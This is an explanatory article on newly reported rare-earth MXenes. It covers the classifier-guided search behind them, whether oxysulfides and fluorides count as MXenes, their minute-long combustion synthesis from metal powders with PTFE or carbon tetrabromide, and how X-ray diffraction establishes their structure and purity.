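| Y2CF2 | 0.343 nm, with carbon between | 0.417 nm |
| Nd2SO2 | 0.442 nm, with sulfur between | 0.377 nm |

In Y2CF2, the metal layers within a sheet are closer together than those of neighbouring sheets, as expected for a layered carbide, but the opposite is true in the neodymium oxysulfide.

The metal–oxygen bonds across the supposed gap in M2SO2 are about as short as those within a sheet, so separating the sheets would mean breaking one strong bond for every metal atom along the plane. The oxysulfides therefore have no natural gap, and they arguably fail the team's own condition about delamination. This doesn't rule out making sheets by chemistry, since MAX phases have no gap either and still yield MXenes. But removing the sulfur, as chemists remove aluminium from a MAX phase, would leave slabs of metal and oxygen, so the oxysulfide would resemble the parent solid more than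 the MXene.

Ferrenti and colleagues group the structure of the oxysulfides with that of lanthanum oxide, and replacing the sulfur in Nd2SO2 with oxygen gives neodymium oxide, Nd2O3, with the same arrangement of atoms. Some of this replacement seems to happen by accident. The researchers compared Nd2SO2 from three different preparations and found evidence that oxygen had replaced some of the sulfur, in amounts that depended on the method. Nobody calls neodymium oxide an MXene, but the formula filter would have rejected it only because it has two elements instead of three.

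Ferrenti and colleagues consider the oxysulfides "quasi-two-dimensional", between a fully three-dimensional oxide and a truly layered one. But by layers they mean the metal–oxygen slabs, and the spacing between these is much closer to that of the three-dimensional oxide. Metal atoms in neighbouring slabs are 0.442 nanometres apart in Nd2SO2, compared with 0.372 in the three-dimensional oxide Nd2O3 and 0.751 in the layered oxide KNdO2.

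Six other compounds probably belong with the oxysulfides, because the supposed faces of their sheets are nitrogen, which, like oxygen, bonds strongly to several metal atoms at once. For one of them, Hf2SN2, Saffar Shamshirgar and colleagues cite a 2013 paper whose title describes sulfur "cross-linking" layers of hafnium and nitrogen. That again puts the sulfur between layers, whereas the MXene description puts it in the middle of one. Including these six, the sheets are doubtful in 22 of the 38 compounds.

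### The fluorides

The fluorides fall between the oxysulfides and the clearly layered chlorides. Saffar Shamshirgar and colleagues describe a van der Waals gap in Tm2CF2, but weak van der Waals forces are only part of what holds the sheets of a fluoride together. In Y2CF2, Druffel and colleagues measured bonds of 0.245 nanometres across the gap and 0.241 nanometres within the sheet, an even closer match than in Ho2CF2. The distance across the gap in Y2CCl2 is 0.477 nanometres, far too long for a bond.

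They also calculated that pulling the sheets apart takes 0.90 joules per square metre for Y2CF2, compared with 0.14 for Y2CCl2 and 0.34 for graphite. Druffel and colleagues concluded that Y2CF2 is an ionic crystal in the direction perpendicular to its sheets, and they called it a three-dimensional stack of "MXene-like sheets". That is more cautious than the Linköping preprint, which counts it among the compounds first described as MXenes. Still, the electron orbitals of neighbouring sheets hardly overlap, so each sheet is close to electrically independent. Chemists have also separated sheets of calcium nitride, Ca2N, even though its calculated energy is higher, at 1.11 joules per square metre. A fluoride can therefore reasonably count as a multilayer MXene, though its sheets are harder to separate.

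### The case for the wider definition

The meaning of "MXene" has broadened, and researchers now also apply it to sheets that never came from a MAX phase. Carbon and nitrogen may not be essential either, since the Chinese Academy of Sciences reports that researchers replaced the X atoms in MAX phases with sulfur, selenium or phosphorus. The word "perovskite" broadened in a similar way, from the name of one mineral, calcium titanate, to thousands of compounds with the same arrangement of atoms. These include the lead halides in solar cells, which contain neither calcium nor oxygen.

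Grouping compounds by structure can also help chemists predict what they can make. *A Panoramic View of MXenes* compared possible MXenes whose atoms had the same surroundings as in four types of bulk solid, and found that the sheets' calculated stability closely followed that of their bulk parents. The Linköping team used its own list in a similar way. It chose rare-earth carbides with halogen faces because the classifier scored that combination most consistently as MXenes. This led to eleven compounds, but the choice drew on the carbide halides, so its success is little evidence of whether the oxysulfides are MXenes.

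A definition based on structure alone would also include compounds that few people would call MXenes, such as tetradymite. This bismuth mineral, known since the nineteenth century, consists of Te-Bi-S-Bi-Te sheets with weak forces between them. The search allowed bismuth as a metal, but none of the final 50 compounds contains it. The team's wider definition still depends partly on chemistry, because it restricts the metal to transition metals, lanthanides and actinides.

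A reasonable compromise would keep the team's choice of elements and apply its delamination condition strictly. The sheet must follow the order T-M-X-M-T, and the bonding between sheets must be clearly weaker than the bonding within them. The fourteen compounds with chlorine, bromine, iodine or tellurium on their faces meet this test, and the two fluorides, Gd2CF2 and Ho2CF2, probably do. Wang, Fang and their colleagues had already called six of these sixteen compounds MXenes. Unless someone else recognized them earlier, the Linköping team can be credited with recognizing the other ten: Gd2CF2, Ho2CF2, Y2CBr2, Sc2NCl2, Zr2NCl2, La2PBr2, La2PI2, Y2PBr2, Zr2PTe2 and Hf2PTe2.

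## Which eleven compounds were made, and how did the old ones point to them?

The Linköping team made seventeen compounds in all, each with the formula M2CT2. Three contain yttrium: Y2CF2, Y2CBr2 and Y2CCl2. For the other fourteen, the team combined each of seven metals (praseodymium, neodymium, samarium, gadolinium, terbium, holmium and thulium) with fluorine and with bromine.

Other chemists had already made six of the seventeen, which leaves eleven new compounds. Druffel and colleagues reported one of the six, Y2CF2, in 2019. The other five (Y2CBr2, Y2CCl2, Gd2CF2, Gd2CBr2 and Ho2CF2) belong to the Treasure Chest and are the five MXenes the team says it rediscovered.

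| Metal | Radius of its 3+ ion | With fluorine | With bromine | With chlorine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praseodymium | 0.099 nm | new | new | – |
| Neodymium | 0.098 nm | new | new | – |
| Samarium | 0.096 nm | new | new | – |
| Gadolinium | 0.094 nm | 1991 | 1985 | – |
| Terbium | 0.092 nm | new | new | – |
| Holmium | 0.090 nm | 1992 | new | – |
| Yttrium | 0.090 nm | 2019 | 1995 | 1986 |
| Thulium | 0.088 nm | new | new | – |

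A year shows when other chemists first reported the compound, and a dash marks a chloride that is not among the seventeen. The radii are standard values for an ion with six neighbours.

The preprint's abstract lists gadolinium among the seven metals in the eleven new compounds, but the table shows no new gadolinium compound. The list matches the metals in the fourteen compounds, but the eleven new ones contain only six of them. Saffar Shamshirgar and colleagues also write that their work adds seven rare-earth metals to the MXene family. Gadolinium belongs in that count if, as they hold, nobody had recognised its old compounds as MXenes.

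The claim that the compounds are new also comes from the team itself. Tb2CBr2 and Ho2CBr2 appear to be among the compounds that Fang and colleagues reported in 2024, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Sublayer Chemistry Enables Semiconducting and Magnetic Lanthanide MXenes* (2026) announced six lanthanide MXenes with chlorine or bromine in July. The five new fluorides don't overlap with that work.

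### From scores to targets

The team settled on rare-earth carbides with halogen faces after summarising the classifier's scores by the element on each site of the structure.

The scores of the 50 compounds on the final list don't explain that choice by themselves. The nine rare-earth carbide halides among them average 0.91, while the sixteen oxysulfides average 0.95. All eleven carbides of titanium, zirconium, niobium, tantalum and molybdenum score at least 0.968. The three rare-earth fluorides average only 0.86, although five of the eleven new compounds are fluorides. The team's summary covered the whole screened set, including compounds that exist only as calculations, and a combination can pass the cutoff consistently without having the highest scores. Even so, human preference probably influenced the choice. MXene researchers already knew the titanium and niobium carbides well, and the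 oxysulfides contain no carbon or nitrogen, so the rare-earth carbides were the obvious place to look for something both new and recognisably an MXene.

The team tried its method on yttrium first, a sensible choice because chemists had already described all three yttrium compounds, so the team could compare its products with published structures. Yttrium also usually has the same charge as the lanthanides, but it has no 4f electrons to complicate the results. Several of the researchers had worked with yttrium before, using a self-sustaining reaction to make a MAX phase containing molybdenum and yttrium.

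After the trial, the team replaced yttrium with other metals and kept the proportions. The recipe for the bromide, for instance, is

4 M + CBr4 + C → 2 M2CBr2

where M can be yttrium, terbium or any of the others. The team extended the fluorides and bromides in this way but made no chloride beyond the yttrium one.

The team also calculated the properties of 45 compounds, each combining one of the three halogens with yttrium or a lanthanide other than promethium, which is radioactive. It did not make 28 of them. Some of the omissions have a plausible chemical reason. Europium and ytterbium can take a charge of 2+, for example, and cerium can take 4+. Dysprosium, erbium and lutetium have no such complication, so the choice among metals like these may have depended on which powders the laboratory had.

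### Balancing the charges

Swapping one rare earth for another works because the electron count that makes these compounds semiconductors stays balanced. Written as charges for two metal atoms, one carbon and two halogens, it is

2 × (+3) + (−4) + 2 × (−1) = 0

The sum is the same for all seven metals, with either fluorine or bromine.

*Pr2CBr*, by Mattausch, Kremer and Simon (2009), describes a solid with the same kind of Pr2C sheet as Pr2CBr2, but with one layer of bromine atoms between sheets instead of two. The two praseodymium atoms give up six electrons, while carbon and the single bromine take only five, leaving one that a second bromine atom would take up. The crystals are black and shiny, and their electrical resistance falls as they cool, as in a metal.

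Fang and colleagues also tested the electron count by making erbium chlorides with one, two or three chlorine atoms per erbium atom and heating each with graphite. In the chloride with one chlorine atom per erbium atom, each erbium atom has two spare electrons, so two erbium atoms can supply the four that a carbon atom needs. Only this chloride produced Er2CCl2. The other two left unreacted graphite and erbium trichloride, which has no spare electrons.

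Whole-number charges are a simplification. Fang and colleagues also measured how tightly the erbium atoms in Er2CCl2 hold certain inner electrons, which depends on how much negative charge the atoms have lost. The value, 169.2 eV, is about three-fifths of the way from erbium metal (167.6 eV) to erbium trichloride (170.2 eV). The erbium atoms therefore keep more of their electrons than they would with a full 3+ charge.

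The charge count is also not enough to predict which structure will form. Zr2CCl2 has two electrons left over and Sc2NCl2 has one, yet both have the T-M-X-M-T sheet. The same elements can also balance in more than one way. In *Neue Gadoliniumcarbidbromide*, Schwanitz‐Schüller and Simon (1985) report heating gadolinium, gadolinium bromide and carbon to between about 900 and 1050 °C and obtaining both Gd2CBr2 and Gd2C2Br2. The second compound has pairs of carbon atoms in place of single ones, and it also balances if each pair has a charge of 4−. A mixture of a metal trifluoride and a metal carbide can balance too, so a chemist who aims for a fluoride such as Tm2CF2 may end up with the mixture.

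### The size of the metal

Charge counting treats all rare earths alike, but their ions shrink steadily along the lanthanide series, from praseodymium to thulium in the table. A structure that suits one ion size may not suit another, so some of the eleven compounds were much more predictable than others.

Terbium and holmium were the safest choices. The terbium ion is smaller than that of gadolinium and larger than those of yttrium and holmium, and chemists had already made the fluorides of all three and the bromides of gadolinium and yttrium. The holmium ion is almost exactly the size of the yttrium ion, so if Y2CBr2 exists, Ho2CBr2 should too. The two crystals also have nearly identical measured dimensions. The pattern of atoms repeats every 0.372 nanometres along the sheet in Ho2CBr2 and every 0.374 in Y2CBr2, and one sheet plus one gap measures 0.976 nanometres in the holmium compound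 and 0.975 in the yttrium one. Thulium is only about 2% smaller than holmium, and a chloride of the still smaller lutetium had been known since 1987.

The other six new compounds contain praseodymium, neodymium or samarium, whose ions are larger than gadolinium's. None of the 50 compounds is a carbide halide of this formula with metal ions this large, so the team went beyond the old examples. It also went against the expectation of Fang and colleagues, who had written that the lanthanides from lanthanum to europium do not readily form such sheets because their large ions tend to have more neighbours. They explained that the halides of these lanthanides tend to form three-dimensional crystals, such as La3CBr3, when they react with carbon.

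The Linköping calculations partly support that expectation. They compare each compound with the most stable combination of other substances that the same atoms could form. The energy of Pr2CBr2 is 0.12 eV per atom higher than that of this combination, compared with 0.09 for the terbium bromide, 0.08 for the gadolinium bromide and 0.07 for the holmium bromide. The bromides with larger metals tend to be less stable. The calculations also predict that the atoms in the bromide and chloride of lanthanum, which has the largest ion in the series, would not stay in their positions.

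But an energy of 0.12 eV per atom does not rule a compound out. Chemists made Gd2CBr2 by ordinary heating in 1985, although its calculated energy is also above zero. The Pr2C sheet was already known too, since Mattausch and colleagues had made Pr2CBr by heating the ingredients at 1140 °C for 18 days. The Linköping reaction finishes within minutes, which may help preserve a less stable compound because the atoms have little time to rearrange into something else.

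### What the search contributed

Only two of the six old compounds that the team remade, Gd2CF2 and Ho2CF2, were tagged as experimental in the databases, so those tags alone would have supplied few of the team's examples. The classifier had accepted the other four, including all three yttrium compounds used in the trial, but the databases did not show that anyone had made them. The team found the earlier syntheses through its own search of the literature.

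This matters most for the bromides, which make up six of the eleven new compounds. Both rare-earth carbide bromides in the Treasure Chest, Y2CBr2 and Gd2CBr2, reached the final list through the literature search. The compounds that passed every automatic step included rare-earth carbides with fluorine or chlorine, but none with bromine. The classifier's scores could still suggest bromides in general, but the evidence that a chemist could make one came from people reading papers.

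A chemist who knew those papers could have reached most of the same targets without a classifier, since replacing one lanthanide with its neighbour is among the first things a solid-state chemist would try. By 2009, Simon's group in Stuttgart had made Gd2CBr2, Gd2CBr and Pr2CBr, which left a particularly clear gap at Pr2CBr2, one of the eleven.

The work in Ningbo comes close to a natural experiment, because Fang and colleagues started from the layered halides of the 1980s and used no machine learning. They remade Sc2CCl2 and Y2CCl2 by their own method, then moved on to chlorides and bromides of gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, holmium, erbium and lutetium. Four of these six metals are absent from the new Linköping compounds (gadolinium, one of the four, is present only in old ones), but both teams remade known compounds and then changed the metal. The Linköping team knew of the Ningbo preprint,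 so its choice of metals may not have depended on the database search alone.

Because the search was by crystal structure, the language and notation of the original papers made no difference. This helped MXene researchers who had not read the halide literature. *Interstitial and intercalation chemistry of the double-metal-layered yttrium monochloride*, for instance, gives a scandium compound as ScClC0.5, which is half of Sc2CCl2.

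The search may also have helped with the larger metals. A chemist who followed Fang and colleagues' rule about the lanthanides from lanthanum to europium would have skipped praseodymium, neodymium and samarium, and so missed six of the eleven compounds. The classifier had no such rule built in, but a chemist who tried every metal in the series would not have skipped those three either.

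## How were they made in minutes without a furnace?

All seventeen compounds were made by self-propagating high-temperature synthesis (SHS). The chemist mixes powders that give off a lot of heat when they react, and heats one spot until the reaction starts. The heat from the reaction sets off the powder beside it, so the reaction spreads through the sample without a furnace. Thermite, the mixture of aluminium and iron oxide that railway crews use to weld rails, works the same way.

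The reaction front moves at about 5 millimetres per second in the synthesis of Ti3AlC2, the parent of the standard MXene, according to the review *Self-Propagating High-Temperature Synthesis as an Enabling Route for High-Entropy MAX Phases* (Bhalli, Aydinyan and colleagues, 2026). At that speed it would cross a one-centimetre pellet in two seconds. Two of the review's four authors, Roman Ivanov and Irina Hussainova of Tallinn University of Technology, also worked on the new MXenes.

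### The heat balance

Whether a mixture keeps burning depends mainly on how hot it gets. Chemists estimate this with the adiabatic temperature, T_ad, which is the temperature the products would reach if all the heat of the reaction went into them and none escaped. It follows from the conservation of energy:

−ΔH = ∫ C dT + L, with the integral running from 298 K to T_ad

ΔH is the enthalpy of the reaction at 298 K (25 °C), which is negative when the reaction gives off heat. C is the total heat capacity of the products, and L is the heat they absorb if they melt or boil on the way up. If C hardly changes with temperature, the formula becomes

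T_ad = 298 K + (−ΔH − L) / C

A mixture therefore burns hotter if it releases more heat, and cooler if it contains inert material that must also be heated. In *Mechanically induced self-propagating reactions*, Tampubolon and Baláž (2026) review a method, closely related to SHS, in which the impacts of a ball mill ignite the powder. They report that both methods were traditionally thought to require a T_ad of at least 1800 K, but that later work has challenged this.

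### From yttrium and Teflon to Y2CF2

The fluorides get their fluorine from polytetrafluoroethylene (PTFE), the plastic sold as Teflon. Saffar Shamshirgar, Ivanov and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid and scalable combustion synthesis of (Mo2/3Y1/3)2AlC i-MAX*, had already used PTFE to keep the reaction going when they made their MAX phase of molybdenum and yttrium. That reaction took one minute and gave a product that was 73.6% MAX phase, with yttrium fluoride (YF3) as one of the main impurities. The fluorine was unwanted in that product, but in the MXene recipe it becomes the termination.

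PTFE suits this purpose remarkably well. It is a chain of carbon atoms with two fluorine atoms on each, so its composition is CF2, which is exactly what a metal needs to become M2CF2. For one C2F4 unit of the chain, the equation is

4 Y + C2F4 → 2 Y2CF2

To start the reaction, a current heats a tungsten coil for about five seconds. Where the pellet reaches 300 to 400 °C, the PTFE chains break down into C2F4 gas. At about 660 °C, the C2F4 molecules break into fragments with one carbon atom and one to three fluorine atoms. These fragments react readily with yttrium, and the heat from that reaction breaks down the PTFE further along, so the pellet needs no more outside heat. The reaction is over and the pellet is back at room temperature within about five minutes, according to Saffar Shamshirgar and colleagues. The pellet comes out green and in one piece.

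### Bromine and chlorine

The other two halogens need different sources. The team used carbon tetrabromide (CBr4) for the bromides and hexachloroethane (C2Cl6) for Y2CCl2. Both contain more halogen per carbon atom than the product does, so the chemist has to add some carbon, as in the bromide recipe already given (4 M + CBr4 + C → 2 M2CBr2). For the chloride the equation is

6 M + C2Cl6 + C → 3 M2CCl2

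Both compounds also change state at much lower temperatures than PTFE. Carbon tetrabromide melts below 100 °C, and hexachloroethane turns directly from solid to vapour. The vapour breaks down into smaller molecules, including carbon tetrachloride and tetrachloroethylene, and finally into carbon and chlorine gas.

| | Y2CF2 | Y2CBr2 | Y2CCl2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halogen source | PTFE | carbon tetrabromide | hexachloroethane |
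| Behaviour on heating | breaks into C2F4 at 300–400 °C | melts at 94 °C, decomposes near 190 °C | turns to vapour near 187 °C |
| Calculated T_ad | 1627 K (1354 °C) | 2519 K (2246 °C) | – |
| Measured temperature | 1740 K (1467 °C) | 2362 K (2089 °C) | – |
| Purity, first and improved | about 60%, then about 90% | about 45%, then over 85% | "high" |

### The ingredients for ten grams

The same equations give the quantities for the new compounds. For example, one mole of Tm2CF2 contains two moles of thulium (2 × 168.93 g), one of carbon (12.01 g) and two of fluorine (2 × 19.00 g), for a total of 387.9 g. Ten grams is therefore 0.0258 moles.

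The reaction needs 2 × 0.0258 moles of thulium, or 8.71 g. PTFE supplies the carbon and fluorine, and 0.0258 moles of CF2 weighs 1.29 g. The two masses add up to ten grams because, in theory, every atom ends up in the product.

The bromide needs proportionally less metal because bromine atoms are heavy. Ten grams of Tm2CBr2 takes 6.63 g of thulium, 3.25 g of carbon tetrabromide and 0.12 g of carbon.

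A real batch gives less, because only about 54% of the team's Tm2CF2 sample was the intended compound. At that purity, the ten grams would contain about 5.4 g of Tm2CF2. A chemist would probably also adjust the amount of carbon, as the team did for yttrium.

### Hotter than the calculated limit

For Y2CBr2, the temperature measured in a pressed pellet is, as expected, below the calculated temperature, T_ad, by 157 K. Bhalli and colleagues note that real samples usually peak below T_ad because some of their heat escapes. For Y2CF2, however, the measured temperature is 113 K above T_ad, which should be the upper limit.

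If T_ad is correct and no energy comes in from outside, the pellet as a whole cannot get hotter than T_ad. Part of it can briefly do so, because hot gas from the front warms powder that has not yet reacted, and that powder then starts from well above 298 K. The coil also warms the powder near it. Measurements at such temperatures can also be off by tens of kelvins. The extra carbon in the improved recipe is an unlikely explanation, because any unreacted carbon absorbs heat.

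The simplest explanation is that the calculated value is too low, and a rough check with standard values supports this. Forming a mole of YF3 from its elements releases about 1,720 kilojoules, while breaking PTFE into its elements takes about 810 kilojoules per mole of C2F4 units. If all the fluorine ended up in YF3, the net release would be about 1,480 kilojoules per mole of C2F4 units. Forming Y2CF2 should release a similar amount, because in the Linköping calculations its energy is at most 0.2 eV per atom above that of the most stable alternative, or up to 190 kilojoules on the same basis.

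The products in the equation contain ten moles of atoms, which need roughly 250 to 300 joules for each kelvin of warming. About 400 kilojoules, plus a little more for melting, would bring them to 1627 K. About three times that much heat is available, so a perfectly insulated pellet should easily pass 2000 K. The measured 1740 K would then be ordinary for a small pellet that lost much of its heat.

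A T_ad above 1627 K would also help explain why the reaction sustains itself, since the traditional minimum for that is 1800 K. But Bhalli and colleagues use that minimum for gasless reactions, and it may not apply here because a gas carries the fluorine to the metal.

Saffar Shamshirgar and colleagues also calculated T_ad for making Y2CF2 from the pure elements and got 2228 K. This is higher than for the reaction with the plastic because no energy goes into breaking the plastic up. But making Y2CF2 from the elements would need fluorine gas, which is extremely dangerous.

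### Two changes that raised the purity

The first attempts produced a good deal of unwanted material, which in the fluoride was YF3. Three fluorine atoms balance yttrium's 3+ charge just as well as the mixture of carbon and fluorine in Y2CF2 does. YF3 has three fluorine atoms per yttrium atom, whereas Y2CF2 has one, so each yttrium atom that becomes YF3 also takes the fluorine meant for two others. A pellet with the right overall composition can still produce YF3, probably because the first fragments of PTFE briefly surround the nearby metal with more fluorine than it needs.

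To remedy this, the team added more carbon than the equation requires. The extra carbon helps form the carbide Y2C, leaving less yttrium to form YF3. Y2C already consists of slabs with carbon between two layers of yttrium, so fluorine only has to cover their surfaces. The share of Y2CF2 in the product rose from about 60% to about 90%.

YF3 need not be a dead end. Druffel and colleagues used it as an ingredient when they made Y2CF2 in 2019, by heating it with yttrium and graphite. The balanced equation is

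4 Y + 2 YF3 + 3 C → 3 Y2CF2

Leftover YF3 in an SHS pellet could in principle react in this way too, but the pellet cools before this slow reaction between solids can get far. Heating the pellet in a furnace afterwards might improve the purity further, but the method would lose its main attraction, which is that it takes minutes and needs no furnace.

When the team made the bromides, bromine escaped from the pressed pellets because carbon tetrabromide decomposes early and reacts violently with the metal. Without enough bromine, some of the metal cannot become Y2CBr2. The team switched to loose powder in a graphite-lined alumina crucible with a fitted lid, and the purity rose from about 45% to over 85%.

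Loose powder probably makes the reaction less vigorous because the grains touch at fewer points. Bhalli and colleagues explain that a denser pellet conducts heat better, so it warms the material ahead of the front more effectively. That helps a weak reaction keep going, but this one was already too vigorous. The lid keeps vapour near the metal for longer. Since the team changed the packing and the container together, the two purity figures don't show which change mattered more. The temperature of 2362 K was measured in the pellet, and the loose powder may have burned at a lower temperature.

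### The Chicago route

Talapin's group in Chicago had already made MXenes directly, but in a furnace. In the 2023 work, Wang and colleagues heated titanium, graphite and titanium tetrachloride together. The MXene Ti2CCl2 first appeared at about 850 °C, and the yield was highest at 950 °C. Above 1000 °C, the main product was ordinary titanium carbide, which has no separate sheets.

Time made less difference than temperature. The MXene had formed after two hours at 950 °C, and the ratio of MXene to carbide hardly changed when the researchers extended the heating to ten days. Purified Ti2CCl2 partly turned into carbide during long heating, but the carbide did not turn back into MXene when they heated it with titanium and a titanium chloride. They concluded that the MXene forms faster than the carbide but is less stable.

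Ti2CCl2 grew from vapour on titanium foil in only 15 minutes, by a method much like the one the group used with zirconium. As the layer of upright sheets thickened, it buckled into bulges that detached as small hollow balls. This exposed the foil again, so growth can continue without a pause.

In December 2025 the Chicago group replaced titanium tetrachloride with tetrachloroethylene, a cheap and stable solvent. Titanium tetrachloride was so reactive that it etched the laboratory's plastic pipettes. According to the University of Chicago, the new method reached 90% MXene by weight, while the 2023 method had never given more than 60%. Talapin estimates that its MXenes cost at least a hundred times less than those made by traditional methods. Corbett's 1986 paper inspired the new method.

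The chemistry resembles that of the Linköping recipes. Tetrachloroethylene is C2Cl4, the chlorine counterpart of the C2F4 units in PTFE, and it also forms when hexachloroethane breaks down in the Linköping recipe for Y2CCl2. With titanium and chlorine in place of yttrium and fluorine, the PTFE equation becomes

4 Ti + C2Cl4 → 2 Ti2CCl2

In both laboratories, one small carbon compound supplies the halogen and at least some of the carbon. The groups probably reached the idea independently, since the Linköping paper on PTFE and the MAX phase appeared online in September 2025, less than three months before the Chicago paper. The Linköping method differs in its source of heat. The university calls it a "completely new way" to make MXenes, which is fair if it means using SHS to make an MXene in one step, but direct synthesis was not new.

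SHS may not work for the titanium MXenes that most laboratories use. The yttrium reactions reached 1467 and 2089 °C, far above the 1000 °C at which titanium carbide became the main product in Chicago. A very short burst of heat might still leave some MXene, but the success with rare earths is little evidence either way.

### A few seconds, or five minutes

Linköping University announced that the team makes MXenes "without external heating in just a few seconds", while the preprint gives about five minutes, including cooling. Both figures can be right if the university counts only the time the reaction front takes to pass through the material. Bhalli and colleagues also describe SHS as taking a few seconds. The five-minute figure is more useful to anyone who wants to handle the product, though it excludes weighing, mixing and pressing the powders.

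Rice University's *Rice lab develops new technique for rapid production of advanced materials* describes another quick method, which takes less than 30 seconds. The chemists rapidly heat a MAX phase, then expose it to chlorine and tetrafluoromethane gas, which remove the aluminium. Nanowerk's *Ultrafast synthesis of MXenes enables scalable production* reports etching within minutes in molten ammonium bifluoride at only 130 °C. But both methods start from a finished MAX phase, which chemists must first make, usually in a furnace. The Linköping reaction goes from metal powder to MXene in one step, so its advantage over the whole route is larger than a comparison of these times shows.

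The claim about external heating holds once the coil has run for five seconds. Most of the energy comes from the metal, which takes a lot of energy to produce because rare earths occur in nature as compounds such as phosphates and carbonates. Refiners make thulium, for instance, by heating its oxide with lanthanum metal and distilling off the thulium. A fair comparison of energy use with acid etching would have to include producing the metal, as well as the furnace that makes the MAX phase for etching.

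### Fewer hazardous chemicals

The SHS recipe needs no hydrofluoric acid and produces no acidic waste water. It also wastes little halogen. In principle, all 1.29 g of PTFE in the thulium example ends up in the product, whereas an etching bath contains far more acid than the reaction consumes. The university's claim of fewer hazardous chemicals and less water is sound on these points.

The remaining hazards depend on the halogen. PTFE is safe enough to coat frying pans, but it releases fumes that can injure the lungs if it overheats. C2F4 is a flammable gas. Fine rare-earth metal powder catches fire easily. Armed forces burn a similar mixture of magnesium and PTFE in decoy flares. The preparation therefore requires the precautions of a pyrotechnics laboratory, although the ingredients are easier to store than concentrated acid.

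Carbon tetrabromide, the halogen source for more than half of the new compounds, is toxic, particularly to the liver, and the team changed its procedure partly because bromine was escaping. Hexachloroethane, which the team used for only one compound, is a suspected carcinogen. It forms substances including chlorine gas and carbon tetrachloride, a liver poison that also damages the ozone layer. For the fluorides, the new method looks clearly safer than etching with hydrofluoric acid, but for the bromides it mostly replaces the acid's dangers with different ones.

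### Scaling up

Saffar Shamshirgar and colleagues describe their method as scalable. The preprint's main text reports experiments with single pellets and a crucible of powder, but no batch mass or production rate. The claim therefore rests mainly on experience with SHS for other materials. Some of that experience is encouraging. Tampubolon and Baláž describe a group that made titanium carbide within 30 minutes by loading 100 grams of titanium and carbon into a ball mill. Wang and colleagues had already made their titanium MXene in batches of several grams.

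A larger batch would get hotter and cool more slowly, because heat escapes only through the surface. A pellet twice as wide and twice as tall contains eight times as much powder but has only four times the surface. The extra heat could help the weaker reactions sustain themselves, but the slower cooling might harm the less stable compounds, such as Pr2CBr2. A large batch of bromide would also release more vapour for the crucible to contain. Making many small batches, or feeding powder continuously through a narrow reaction zone, would avoid some of these problems.

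The supply of raw materials also limits which MXenes can be made on a large scale. Industry already uses millions of tonnes of titanium tetrachloride to make white pigment and titanium metal, so *The 2D Materials Roadmap* (2025) predicts that chemical plants could make large amounts of Ti2CCl2 from it and natural gas, at a price between that of the pigment and that of carbon nanotubes. Thulium, which makes up 87% of the weight of Tm2CF2, is one of the scarcest rare earths and has no comparable supply. Yttrium, neodymium and praseodymium are much more plentiful, so their compounds are better candidates for large-scale production.

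## How do we know what was made, and how pure is it?

A pellet that has just burned contains the intended MXene and whatever else formed during the few seconds of burning. The Linköping team therefore had to show that each new compound exists and measure how much of the powder it makes up. The team's images of the atomic layers in Tm2CF2 are good evidence that it exists, but the compound made up only about 54% of the powder.

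The preprint's main text describes three of the eleven compounds in detail: Tm2CF2, Ho2CBr2 and Pr2CBr2. The measurements on the other eight are in its supplement.

### Measuring the layers with X-rays

The main test is X-ray diffraction. When X-rays hit a stack of sheets at an angle θ, every sheet reflects a small part of the beam. The part from the second sheet travels further than the part from the first, by 2d sin θ, where d is the layer repeat (one sheet plus one gap). The reflections reinforce one another only when this extra distance is a whole number, n, of wavelengths λ. This is Bragg's law:

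nλ = 2d sin θ

Many laboratory instruments use X-rays from copper, with a wavelength of 0.15406 nanometres, and plot the signal against 2θ. The layer repeat of Tm2CF2 is 0.625 nanometres, so for n = 1

sin θ = 0.15406 / (2 × 0.625) = 0.123, which gives 2θ = 14.2°

Ho2CBr2, whose layers repeat every 0.976 nanometres, has its first peak at 9.1°. Instruments can usually separate peaks about a tenth of a degree apart, so a fluoride is easy to tell from a bromide. Compounds of similar metals are harder to tell apart. The first peak of Ho2CF2 is at 14.0°, close to that of the thulium compound, and the first peaks of Ho2CBr2 and Y2CBr2 almost coincide. Peak heights help in such cases, because X-rays scatter from electrons, and a holmium atom has 67 electrons while an yttrium atom has 39.

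Rietveld refinement uses the whole pattern instead of a single peak, which gives only one distance. A program starts from an assumed crystal structure, calculates the position, height and width of every peak, and adjusts the structure until the calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. The pattern has dozens of peaks, but only four numbers describe the structure of an M2CT2 crystal, so a badly wrong structure is unlikely to fit.

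If the powder is a mixture, the program fits several structures at once. The share by weight of each substance, W, follows from how strongly its pattern contributes:

W = SZMV / (the sum of SZMV over all the substances)

S is the factor by which the program scales that substance's pattern, Z is the number of formula units in its unit cell, M is the mass of one formula unit, and V is the cell's volume. The result for the intended compound is the phase purity.

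The phase purity covers only the crystalline substances in the fit. Soot and other disordered material produce a broad hump instead of peaks, so the share of MXene in the powder can be lower than the phase purity. Soot could well form here because the halogen sources are carbon compounds that break down in the heat.

A powder also gives less information than a single crystal, because its grains point in all directions and peaks from different sets of atomic planes overlap. In 1985 Schwanitz‐Schüller and Simon measured 123 independent reflections for Gd2CBr2, and their structure reproduced them with an average error of 7.4%. In that respect, the structure of Gd2CBr2 is better supported than those of the eleven new MXenes, which are powders.

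### The thulium fluoride

The refinement for Tm2CF2 showed two impurities, the carbide Tm2C3 and the trifluoride TmF3. The strong peaks of both impurities lie well above 20°, so they do not overlap the MXene's first peak, at 14.2°, even in a half-pure sample. The atoms in the MXene repeat every 0.361 nanometres along the sheet. The layers repeat every 0.625 nanometres, which is within 0.5% of the calculated 0.622.

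Such a mixture is not inevitable for this kind of compound. Druffel and colleagues obtained Y2CF2 in high yield and purity with a slow furnace reaction. The impurities also give a clue to what happened in the thulium pellet. Together they contain more carbon than the MXene does, as the balanced equation shows:

3 Tm2CF2 + 3 C = 2 Tm2C3 + 2 TmF3

Ingredients in the exact proportions of Tm2CF2 could not produce only these three substances. Either the recipe included extra carbon, or some of the thulium ended up in a form the fit did not include, such as leftover metal. Extra carbon raised the purity of the yttrium fluoride, but too much might produce more thulium carbide.

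The team also measured which elements the powder contains, using energy-dispersive X-ray analysis (EDX). In this method, an electron microscope's beam knocks electrons out of the inner shells of atoms, which then emit X-rays at energies characteristic of each element. The measured ratio of thulium to fluorine was about 1:1, which matches the formula.

The team measured the 1:1 ratio of thulium to fluorine on the layered grains. A grain of TmF3 would have given 1:3, and a grain of Tm2C3 would have contained no fluorine. The same ratio would mean little as an average for the whole powder. The right-hand side of the equation also has six thulium atoms and six fluorine atoms, so a pellet containing no MXene could give that average.

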